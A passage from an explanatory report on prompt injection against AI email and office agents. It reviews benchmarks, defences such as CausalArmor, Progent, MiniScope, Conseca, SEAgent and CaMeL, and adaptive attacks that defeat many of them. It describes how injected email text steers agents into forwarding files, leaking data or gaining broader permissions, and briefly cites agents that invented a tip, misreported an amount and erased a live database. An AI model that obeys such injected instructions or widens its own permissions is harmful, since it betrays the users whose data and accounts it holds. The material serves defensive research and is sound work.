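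| Utility under attack | The share of attacked tasks in which the agent still does what its user asked, without harmful side effects |
| Attack success rate | The share of attacked tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted |

A developer needs all three measures because the attack success rate alone is easy to reduce. An agent that refuses to open any email has a rate of zero but completes none of its email tasks. An injection can also confuse an agent so much that it completes neither the user's task nor the attacker's, which lowers utility under attack without counting as a successful attack.

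The 629 tests in the original version combine 97 user tasks with only 27 attacker goals, so many differ only in the user's task. Nearly all of those goals are actions, such as sending a message or making a payment, so the benchmark would mostly miss false summaries like the one in Gibney's test. It also gives no credit to an agent that warns its user about the attack.

AgentDojo's most serious limit is that researchers usually run it with a few standard, public attack texts. A low attack success rate shows that a defence stops those texts, but somebody who studied the defence might write a new attack that gets past it.

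### Defences that work on the model or its input

The easiest defence is to change the prompt. The developer can mark the email's text as untrusted, or repeat the user's request after it. Kim and colleagues found that these changes do not reduce the agent's utility or slow it down, but that they also do not secure it.

A second approach is to train the model on many examples in which a document contains instructions that conflict with the user's request, and reward it for following the user. Some methods also reserve markers for the user's instructions. Software removes these markers from any outside text so that an attacker can't forge them, but the model still has to learn to follow the marked instructions over any others.

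A third approach places a classifier, usually a smaller model, between the tools and the agent. It reads each email or web page and blocks anything that looks like an injection. In the AgentDojo tests by Kim and colleagues, classifiers were effective and fairly quick, but they lowered utility a lot because they also rejected harmless material. An office assistant's user might never see a supplier's email that says "please forward this to your accounts team", for example.

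CausalArmor, the defence that Kim and colleagues propose, tries to avoid this by checking only when the agent is about to do something risky, such as sending an email or deleting a file. It then measures how much each piece of text contributed to that decision. For a piece of text S, a full context C and a proposed action Y, the contribution is

log P(Y given C) − log P(Y given C without S).

In the invoice example, the assistant might be about to send the contracts to a stranger. If the software removes the user's request from the context, the action remains about as likely as before, but removing the supplier's email makes it very unlikely. The email is therefore causing the action, so a second model removes the suspicious instructions from it and the agent tries again. If the assistant were forwarding the invoice to the accountant instead, removing the user's request would make the biggest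 difference, and the software would allow the action.

The makers of most commercial models don't let outsiders calculate these probabilities, so CausalArmor estimates them with a smaller open model. This adds about 10% to the time of a single call to the agent's model. On AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, attack success fell to nearly zero while utility stayed close to that of an undefended agent.

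Kim and colleagues also derive a mathematical bound on the chance of a successful attack, but it assumes that the agent is good enough at choosing safe actions and the second model is good enough at removing injections. An attacker would try to break those assumptions. The method would also have trouble with a request such as "do what this email asks", where the agent's decision should depend on the email. Because the method checks only risky tool calls, it would not examine a plain summary.

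### Attacks designed for the defence

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested 12 defences from earlier papers against attackers who knew the defence. Some of the defences were against prompt injection and others were against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers from a model. Most of the earlier papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences with success rates above 90%.

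The researchers attacked the defences repeatedly, using each failure to improve the next attempt. In one version, a language model proposed attack texts, a program scored how close each came to working, and the model used the scores to write better ones. The researchers also used reinforcement learning and, where they had access to a model's internals, calculated which changes to the text would help most. In a separate competition, more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

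The 12 defences covered all three approaches above:

- **Prompting.** Marking untrusted text and repeating the user's request both failed more than 95% of the time.
- **Training.** Models trained to separate instructions from data also gave way. One of them, Meta SecAlign, followed the attacker in 96% of cases.
- **Filtering.** Three of the four classifiers let through more than 90% of the attacks. The fourth, PIGuard, did best, at 71%.

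Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request hidden. If the agent still makes the same tool call, the email must have caused it. This test is similar to CausalArmor's. The attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time even when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew about it.

These percentages don't describe the assistants people use today. Many of the defences protected small or older models, and the automated attacks could make far more attempts than a criminal could make against one company without being noticed. The study's main lesson for testing is that a defence can score almost perfectly against fixed attacks and still fail against one that adapts.

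Developers have since made their own tests harder. Anthropic's system cards now include adaptive attacks and report how the success rate rises with repeated attempts. Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor against DoomArena, in which the attacker generates new injections from the conversation, and again report a success rate near zero, though the defence's designers still chose which attack to run. Other researchers no longer rely on the model to resist injections. They either put the protection in software around it, as CaMeL does, or avoid giving one agent a risky combination of permissions. In *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, a page that advertises a product, Sublime Security acknowledges that there is "no complete technical solution".

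### Success rates in 2026 system cards

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. The outside attacks come from Gray Swan, a company that specialises in testing AI models. "Safeguards" are extra checks that Anthropic places around the model.

| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, in a restricted environment | 200 | 0% | |
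| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen | 1 | 17.8% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 1 | 7.03% | 2.09% |

VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 results in February 2026 and the Opus 4.8 results later. The coding rate seems to have risen between the two models, but the second test used an adaptive attacker and may have been harder. Rates from different cards don't reliably measure progress unless the test stayed the same.

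Opus 5, released in July 2026, allows a fairer comparison. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers' success rate after 15 attempts in Gray Swan's general test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. No attacks on browser agents worked in 129 test scenarios. VentureBeat's headline rate for Opus 4.8 in a browser was 31% before safeguards.

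This is a big improvement, and training evidently helps much more than the 2025 results suggested. But with zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3% (at the 95% confidence level), if the scenarios were a random sample of those an agent might meet. The Decoder also says that Opus 5 is nearly immune "in its own software", so part of the result may be due to Anthropic's safeguards, which another company's email assistant might not have.

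OpenAI's published results are harder to compare. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks typed directly into a chat with GPT-5.6 rarely worked, while attacks through tools and outside content worked more often. Only the second kind matters for an assistant that reads mail from strangers. In September, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

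Few tests measure prompt injection through email alone. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Email (n=50)*, a leaderboard from May 2026, lists attack success rates of 20% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2% for Claude Opus 4.6. With 50 cases, these rates correspond to ten, six and one successful attacks, so small differences between models mean little.

### From one attempt to many

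An attacker can send more than one email. If each has an independent probability *p* of working, the probability that at least one of *n* emails works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The results for Claude Opus 4.5, the late-2025 model, provide a check on this formula. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single very strong attack by Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time. For ten attempts, the formula gives 1 − 0.953^10, or about 38%.

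| Attempts | Calculated, if attempts are independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts but badly for 100, probably because attempts on the same task are not independent. The model resists some attacks consistently, and once attacks on the easier targets have succeeded, further attempts achieve less. Even so, a persistent attacker had a better-than-even chance of succeeding, although the success rate for one attempt looked small.

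Here *n* counts only malicious emails that reach the agent, and most will be cruder than Gray Swan's. No published figure shows how many such emails an ordinary inbox receives.

The lack of independence can also help the attacker. If thousands of companies use the same model with the same software, an email that works against one will probably work against many others. An attacker could test emails privately on a copy of the assistant until one works, and only then send it out. A success rate of 4.7% per attempt would then be a poor guide to how many attacks succeed, because the companies would all receive the email that had worked in testing.

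## Limiting an agent's permissions to the task

Even a successful prompt injection can only make an agent do what its permissions allow. The hard part is working out, once the user has typed the request, which permissions the task needs.

### Turning a request into permissions

The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can choose its permissions in advance. A reviewer can read the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent works out its steps as it goes, so there is no such code to read. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs to open the issue's page and write in the comment box, and should have no other access to GitLab or to the user's browser session.

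The user might then ask for a summary of the same issue, which requires different permissions. The software could clear the agent's memory and choose new permissions. That is safe, but the agent loses whatever it had learned. If the software keeps the memory, any text from strangers in it could influence the choice of new permissions.

The available permissions are also coarse. Most mail and file services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an app access without sharing a password. Each grant covers one or more scopes, such as "read mail" or "send mail". Gmail offers programs 79 operations but only ten scopes, according to Zhu, Tseng and colleagues in *MiniScope* (2025).

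Adding more scopes would help only up to a point. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that a scope specifies a kind of action but not its target. For example, a "send mail" scope allows messages to a stranger as well as to the accountant. No fixed list of scopes could include "send this invoice to this accountant", because that permission makes sense only for one task.

### Seven limits on the office assistant

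The office assistant in the invoice example started with access to all of its user's mail and files. The table shows what happens if the user limits that access in different ways.

| Limit | Failure it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access to mail | The assistant emails the contracts to a stranger or deletes the supplier's messages | It can't forward the invoice, so the user has to, and it may summarise the invoice wrongly |
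| Drafts without sending | An email goes out before the user has seen it | The user sends the draft without checking the address |
| An approved recipient list | The invoice goes to a stranger | The accountant receives the wrong file or a false note about bank details |
| Access to one mail thread | Another email in the inbox takes over the assistant, or its contents leak | The supplier's own message contains malicious instructions |
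| A credential that expires after the task | A malicious email arrives next week and finds the assistant still able to send | Anything that happens during the task |
| A separate account for the agent | The assistant reaches the rest of the user's mailbox, or people mistake its messages for the user's | Anything involving the mail that the user passes to that account |
| Reversible deletion | The user permanently loses mail | Nobody notices the deletion until the recovery period is over |

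The limits work best together. An assistant can still finish the job if it can read only the supplier's thread and write only to the accountant, and if that access lasts only ten minutes. But none of the seven limits prevents a false report.

Services don't always offer these limits separately. Gmail's permission for managing drafts also allows sending, so other software has to enforce a drafts-only rule. Microsoft has a mail permission that allows drafting but not sending, though it also allows deleting mail. Neither company offers a permission limited to one thread or one recipient.

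Small differences in a limit can determine whether it stops an attack. A rule allowing an agent to email any colleague would have let through the forwarding request in the phishing campaign of October 2026, but a list of exact addresses would have stopped it. An agent with read-only access can still leak data through a web image, as in EchoLeak.

Expiry is easy to overlook because an agent can hold a permission for a long time without misusing it. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes whether the agent had a right to make each call from whether it loses the permission once it has finished with it. An assistant that forwards an invoice correctly but keeps its sending rights afterward meets only the first condition.

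### Checking each tool call

Developers can enforce limits that a service doesn't offer by adding a policy check, which is ordinary code between the model and its tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five things these limits can cover: which tools the agent sees, whether the current step needs the tool, the values in the call, how much data comes back, and what a subagent may do.

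Developers often limit an agent's permissions only by choosing its tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several agent frameworks and found that they let a developer choose an agent's tools but, by default, don't authorise each call. If an assistant built this way has an email tool, it can email anyone.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that does cover the values. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and can set conditions on the inputs. A policy for the invoice task might have two rules:

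- Allow a mail search if the sender is the supplier.
- Allow forwarding if the recipient is the accountant.

Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it. This check doesn't use a language model, so instructions in a malicious email can't bypass it. When Progent blocks a call, the agent receives an error message with the reason and can continue with the user's task.

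A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has opened any mail. The request doesn't identify which message contains the invoice, so the policy has to allow forwarding any message to the accountant. Once the agent finds the invoice, the model can propose a stricter policy that allows forwarding only that message.

A solver, which is a program that settles questions of formal logic, compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that the old policy allows and A(P′) is the set that the new one allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

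A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A new policy that allows anything the old one refused is an expansion and needs approval. If text in the invoice tricks the model into adding a stranger's address, the solver will detect the expansion.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as both the agent and the policy writer.

| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
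| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with automatic approval of every expansion | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Utility stayed about the same. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a careful user would have faced few requests. On Agent Security Bench, a similar test with ten kinds of agent, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

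AgentDojo includes a cruder defence, a filter that uses a model to pick the tools a task needs and removes the others. It did worse than Progent on both security and utility, because it had to block a tool completely or allow every use of it, and couldn't limit a tool to calls with certain values.

The AgentDojo results depend partly on Shi and colleagues' choice to let the agent use ordinary read-only tools freely, so the test mostly measured limits on actions rather than on reading. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on how good its policies are, and that malicious text in a tool result could loosen those policies. The solver prevents this from happening unnoticed, but a user who approves every request would still allow it.

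### Choosing from a service's own permissions

MiniScope, the system that Zhu and colleagues built, doesn't need anyone to write rules about recipients or files. It finds the narrowest combination of scopes that a service already offers, in five steps:

1. Software reads the service's documentation and lists the operations that each scope permits. One scope ranks above another if it permits everything the other does and more.
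2. The agent submits a plan of the calls it wants to make.
3. A solver chooses the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan.
4. The user approves any new scope once, for the session or permanently, or refuses it.
5. Software checks every call against the approved scopes. It also keeps the user's real credentials, so the agent never has them.

The third step is a standard optimisation problem. Let x_v be 1 if the solver chooses scope v and 0 if it does not. The solver minimises

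Σ cost(v) · x_v,

subject to the condition that at least one chosen scope permits each planned call. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits. Suppose "read mail" permits 30 operations, "send mail" permits one, and "full access" permits 79. To read and forward an invoice, the solver would choose the first two scopes, at a total cost of 31.

Permission hierarchies in real services are less tidy. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorised through more than one branch. A scope with a broader-sounding name sometimes permits fewer operations.

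Zhu and colleagues compared MiniScope with language models given the same plans and lists of scopes. They used a model to generate the requests from the real operations of ten services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. Proprietary models chose the best set of scopes 70–83% of the time, and open models did so 20–34% of the time. On tasks across several apps, GPT-5's choices permitted 12% more operations than MiniScope's, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's permitted 47% more. The choices of Qwen3-30B, a small open model, permitted more than twice as many operations as MiniScope's. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time.

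The comparison used MiniScope's own answer as the standard, so no other method could score better. The standard is also debatable, because counting operations gives the same weight to reading a label and deleting a message. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found that the published scopes of Google and Microsoft can leave several minimal sets of permissions for a task, none narrower than the others. MiniScope's formula picks one, but a user who cares more about privacy than about preventing deletions might prefer another.

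Zhu and colleagues did not measure how many attacks MiniScope stops. MiniScope can't prevent misuse within an approved scope, so an assistant with permission to send mail could still send the invoice to a stranger. It also works from the agent's plan, which an attacker may have influenced. In one of their examples, an email about an event tells the agent to delete the message after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope correctly calculates that the plan needs full access, so only the user can notice that a reply shouldn't require deletion.

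### A policy for each request

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a language model writes the agent's security policy without seeing anything an attacker could have written. The model receives the user's request, descriptions of the tools, and information that the developer trusts, such as email addresses and file names, but not the contents of emails. For each tool, the model writes whether the agent may use it, what the inputs must look like, and a short reason that a person can check. Ordinary code then enforces the policy.

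For a request to answer urgent work emails, the model allowed sending only from Alice, the user, to work.com addresses, with "urgent" in the subject line, and it prohibited deletion. Such conditions can easily be too loose. The published rule searches for "@work.com" anywhere in the recipient's address, so an address ending in "@work.com.attacker.example" would pass.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 file and email tasks, five times each, with Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old Google model.

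| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked the inappropriate action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| The same for every task: allow everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| The same for every task: prevent all changes | 0.0 | Yes |
| A new policy for each task | 12.0 | Yes |

The inappropriate action was forwarding emails about security problems, as instructed in a planted message. Conseca allowed this only when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. One planted message is a small test of security, and 20 hand-written tasks can't show how well the method would work in an office. But the result shows that one fixed policy can be too strict and another too loose for the same tasks.

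The method has trouble when the permissions depend on information the policy writer isn't allowed to see. If the user asks the assistant to do whatever the manager's latest email requests, the model writing the policy can't read the email and has to guess which permissions to grant.

*Beyond OAuth* proposes a similar approach called PAuth, which turns each task into signed permissions for particular operations and targets. In the paper's tests on AgentDojo and a separate OpenClaw set-up, PAuth allowed every ordinary task and blocked every malicious call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a request can be ambiguous, and that someone could manipulate a prompt to request broader permissions than the user intended.

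### Rules that neither the agent nor its task can change

In mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules that programs and ordinary users can't override. Ji, Wu and colleagues adapt this idea to agents with SEAgent, a system described in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026). They label every tool once instead of writing a policy for each task. The labels cover what the tool acts on, whether it reads or changes things, how sensitive it is, and whether its results are private or come from an unverified source.

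As the agent works, SEAgent graphs which tools have passed it information and which tools it has called since, then checks the graph against a few hand-written rules. One rule blocks a sensitive change if the agent has already read unverified material from outside. Another blocks the email tool after the agent has read highly sensitive personal data. A third prevents an unverified agent from using a sensitive tool, whether directly or by asking a trusted agent to use it. The indirect route would be a new version of Hardy's confused deputy.

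On AgentDojo, the rules reduced attack success from 39.14% to 0%. Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on a different test, API-Bank. SEAgent raised no false alarms there in tasks with one or two tools, and two in tasks with three or more, a rate of 5.13%. Both times, the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia, which the researchers had labelled as unverified, and SEAgent then stopped it from recording health data or booking an appointment.

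API-Bank may not show how much legitimate work the first rule would block for an office assistant. A supplier's email is unverified outside material, and a developer might well label forwarding it a sensitive change. If so, the rule would block the invoice task even without an attack. Labelling the mailbox as trusted would allow the task, but would also let through any malicious instructions in the invoice.

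SEAgent allows any call that no rule forbids, the opposite of Progent's default. It is also less mandatory than the name suggests, because a developer can set a rule to prompt the user for approval instead of blocking the call, and the user can then permanently allow that pattern.

The four systems fail in different ways when their policies are wrong:

| System | Who or what writes the policy | If the policy is too loose | If the policy is too strict |
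|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A language model, with optional fixed rules from people | The harmful call goes through | The agent gets an error and tries another way, or someone approves an expansion |
| MiniScope | A solver, from the service's scopes and the agent's plan, with the user's approval | The agent can do anything within the scope | The software rejects the call, and the user can grant more access |
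| Conseca | A language model that sees only trusted information | The harmful call goes through | The agent gets the reason and tries again, but gives up if the refusals continue |
| SEAgent | People write the rules, and a model proposes labels for people to check | No rule matches, so the call goes through | The software blocks the call until someone changes the rule or label |

### Combinations of permissions

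Some permissions are much more dangerous together than apart. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining three capabilities in one agent: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may control, and a way to send data out. An attacker can then use that text to tell the agent to collect the data and send it to them. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft.

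The office assistant has all three capabilities, because it reads the user's mail, opens a supplier's message and can forward files. It has to open the supplier's message to get the invoice. Giving it a separate account that contains only the invoice would remove its access to most of the private data. A strict recipient list would prevent an attacker from receiving any data, if the assistant had no other way to send data out, such as loading a web image.

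Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies a similar idea to more kinds of harm. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

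The last property makes Meta's rule stricter than Willison's. An assistant that can email only the accountant can't send data to an attacker. But it still communicates externally, and a malicious invoice could cause it to send the accountant false bank details, so Meta's rule would require the user to approve the email. The rule would also apply to an agent that can delete files but can't send them anywhere.

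Meta's diagram, as Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes it, labels the overlap of any two properties "Safe". That is too strong, because agents with only two of the properties have caused harm:

| Agent | Untrusted text | Private or sensitive access | Can change or send something | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibney's email summariser | Yes | Yes | No | It gave the user a false amount |
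| Claude on the Philadelphia police website | Yes | No | Yes | It submitted an invented tip |
| Replit's coding agent | No | Yes | Yes | It erased a live database |

Only the first of these involved an attack. Meta presents its rule as a way to avoid the worst consequences of prompt injection and doesn't claim that it prevents accidents or false statements. Users who read "Safe" more broadly could give an agent with two of the properties far more freedom than it should have.

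### Asking the user to approve

Requiring approval limits an agent's permissions by having a person decide each time. Zhu and colleagues describe how its use varied across products in late 2025. Claude showed the inputs and asked for approval before every call to a tool the user had added. Codex asked before riskier actions, such as using the network. For ready-made connections to services such as Gmail, ChatGPT and Claude asked once, when the user set them up. People who built their own agents often gave them full access and never had to approve anything.

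Frequent requests give users more chances to stop a mistake, but users also get used to clicking without reading. The best-known evidence is *Android Permissions* (2012), in which Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of users paid attention to permissions when installing a phone app. In their online survey, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Those screens appeared once per app and described broad categories, while agents ask much more often and may ask about a particular email, so the figures may not carry over.

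Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests to estimate how often MiniScope would ask users for confirmation. The confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the user's habits. A simulated security-conscious user received about four times as many confirmation requests when the software asked about each operation separately. The experiment used rules and a language model in place of real users, so it shows how many confirmation requests people would receive but not how carefully they would read them.

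Progent's test of human review has a related weakness. Attack success fell to 0% when a person removed every inappropriate rule, but someone checking policies for an experiment may be more careful than a user hurrying to finish a task. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that users may wrongly approve expansions of an agent's permissions.

The content of a permission request matters as much as its frequency. If the model writes the request, the text can misdescribe the action, just as a final report can. A user might approve "Forward the invoice to your accountant?" when the tool call contains a stranger's address. Software can avoid this by filling in the request from the tool call itself, with the full address and the names of the attachments. MiniScope takes its descriptions from the service's documentation, and SEAgent shows the path that the information took.

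Even a correct description of a request may not prevent a mistaken approval. In the October phishing campaign, a controller could have read the plausible address and still approved the request. The request also has to reach the right person. In *Agents of Chaos*, Ash's request went to a stranger instead of Ash's owner.

### Permissions that add up across agents

An agent with narrow permissions can cause harm through another agent. Suppose the office assistant can read invoices and save them to a shared folder, and a payment agent can read that folder and pay suppliers. Each has only the permissions its job requires, but a malicious invoice can reach the agent that makes payments.

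*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes counting such indirect power. The method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write what the second reads, or if the two can message each other. The connection must also reach a risk level the company has chosen. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes everything that the agents along its arrows can do.

To measure the risk, Parisel arranges the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top and departments below. For two different resources, the distance is

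d = F × 2^−(2D + 1),

where D is the depth of the smallest part of the tree that contains both. F runs from 1 for ordinary resources to 2 for the most sensitive. If the shared folder is in the office department and the payment records are in finance, only the whole company contains both, so D is 0. With the highest sensitivity, d is 2 × 0.5, or 1. If both were in the same department, D would be 1 and d would be 0.25.

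The score for an arrow is the largest such distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant's arrow to the payment agent would count when the records are in finance but not when they share a department. This is a weakness, because the money is equally at risk in both cases. Parisel says the score measures how far a connection reaches across the company, not how serious the action is, and lets the company choose the threshold.

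The theory is a way to find connections that deserve review, and Parisel intends it to supplement least privilege. An arrow doesn't prove that one agent can control another. Parisel illustrates the method with an invented company, so nobody yet knows how many of its warnings would be useful in a real company.

### Current defaults and standards

Zhu and colleagues compared the access that ChatGPT and Claude requested in late 2025 with the minimum needed for the features each connection offered. They measured access by the number of operations the permissions allowed.

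| Service | ChatGPT requested | ChatGPT needed | Claude requested | Claude needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 50 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Google's file storage | 27 | 27 | 45 | 27 |
| Notion | 32 | 13 | 32 | 29 |
| Dropbox | 44 | 25 | Not tested | Not tested |

Six of the nine connections had more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connection was advertised as only reading mail, but its permissions also allowed it to change and delete mail. Removing the extra access would not have made the product less useful. Both companies have changed their products many times since, so these figures may no longer apply.

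Some default settings now interrupt users less often. Willison notes that in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, in which a model makes most approval decisions in place of the user, the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans. This prevents users from approving requests carelessly because they are tired, but it replaces their judgement with another model's. For email, Egbon's *Claude Can Help Manage Your Email Inbox* (2026) advises users not to let Claude send messages without their approval.

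Developers give similar advice to companies that deploy agents. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent may take, and tells security teams to verify whom the agent is acting for. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends that agents start with minimal scopes and request more as they need them.

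In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers industry standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. In a related paper, NIST asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents and authorise their actions. Common standards could make it easier to enforce the same limit across services, but a standard way to request access won't narrow that access unless each service offers narrow permissions. Gmail, for example, has no scope that limits an agent to a single thread.

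### The cost to usefulness

The main objection to narrow permissions is that people want agents because they can handle tasks nobody planned for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says this flexibility tempts developers to grant broad access from the start. Using an assistant that asks for access to each file may take longer than doing the work by hand.

The experiments partly support this objection. In Tsai and Bagdasarian's test, the agent completed no tasks under the policy that blocked all changes. Even the policies written for each task reduced completions from 14 to 12, partly because the agent couldn't work around the loss of small conveniences. For example, when a policy blocked the command the agent normally used to create a summary file, the agent failed to find another way to make one.

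Progent's results suggest that limiting an agent's permissions can interfere little with its work, but Shi and colleagues note that many AgentDojo requests state their goals clearly. A model can easily work out which permissions such a request needs. Real users also ask agents to "sort out" an inbox or deal with whatever has come in, and these requests could justify almost any action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks, and says that researchers haven't agreed on how to do so.

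How much strict limits hinder an assistant therefore depends heavily on the request. Forwarding one invoice requires access to one message and one recipient, so strict limits hardly hinder that task. If the request is to sort out the inbox, the user could let the assistant read everything and move messages to folders, but keep sending and permanent deletion for themselves. The assistant would finish less of the work, and the user would have to send the replies.

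## Keeping untrusted text from steering an agent's actions

Narrow permissions limit what a fooled agent can do, but a stranger's email can still determine which of the permitted actions it takes. Several research groups have therefore designed agents assuming that a language model will sometimes obey malicious text. They use ordinary code to control what that text can affect, rather than trying to make the model more resistant.

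### One model plans and another reads

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the agent's work between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads an email or a web page. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, runs the tool calls and passes material between the two models.

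If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the work goes like this:

1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller inserts the email's text and sends it to the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that it is ready.
4. The privileged model writes a reply containing the name $VAR2, and the controller replaces the name with the summary when it shows the reply to the user.

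If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything. The privileged model may see the quarantined model's answer directly if the controller can confirm it is one of a few fixed options, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice", because these options leave no room for an instruction.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. An attacker could also persuade the user to paste malicious text into a request.

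In 2025, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out another gap. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps without reading the notes. But the quarantined model has to find the address in them, and malicious text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

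*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses such designs with computer-checked proofs and reaches the same conclusion. With two models, an injection can't add a request, but it can corrupt an answer, which can then leak private data.

### How CaMeL runs a request

Debenedetti and colleagues closed this gap with CaMeL, a system they introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. Willison describes how it handles a request:

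1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. At this point no model has read any untrusted text.
2. A custom interpreter, the software that runs the program, carries out its steps.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and the people who may read it. A value that the program derives from another one inherits its tags.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If the policy doesn't allow the call, the software can ask the user.

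The paper calls these tags capabilities, though they are closer to labels than to the tokens Hardy meant, which give their holder the right to use a file.

Suppose the user of the office assistant asks it to send the supplier's latest invoice to the accountant, and says that the accountant's address is in the supplier's email. The privileged model might write this program:

```
email   = latest_email(sender="billing@supplier.example")
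address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the accountant's address", email)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=email.invoice)
```

The policy allows sending only to people in the user's address book. The table compares a run on an ordinary email with a run on one that contains instructions to return a different address.

| | Ordinary email | Email with an injected recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Value of `address` | lee@accountants.example | lee@accountants-pay.example |
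| Recorded source of `address` | The supplier's email | The supplier's email |
| In the address book | Yes | No |
| Result | The interpreter sends the invoice | The interpreter stops and asks the user |

The program is the same in both runs. The malicious text changes one value, but it can't add a line that deletes mail or attaches the contracts. If the user had typed the accountant's address, the privileged model would have written it into the program, and nothing in the email could have changed it. The record of permitted readers makes further rules possible, such as one that stops the program from sending a file to anyone who isn't permitted to read it.

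### What CaMeL guarantees

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent protected by CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The protected agent used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended one. CaMeL is meant to stop a particular kind of attack, and no attack of that kind succeeded.

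*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes the two attacks that AgentDojo counted as successful. In one, the agent quoted hotel reviews, and the benchmark's checking code wrongly counted a success because the quotation included the attacker's words. In the other, the user had asked the agent to make a payment using the details in a file, which the attacker had changed. CaMeL's claimed protections don't cover this, because the user had let the file's contents determine whom to pay.

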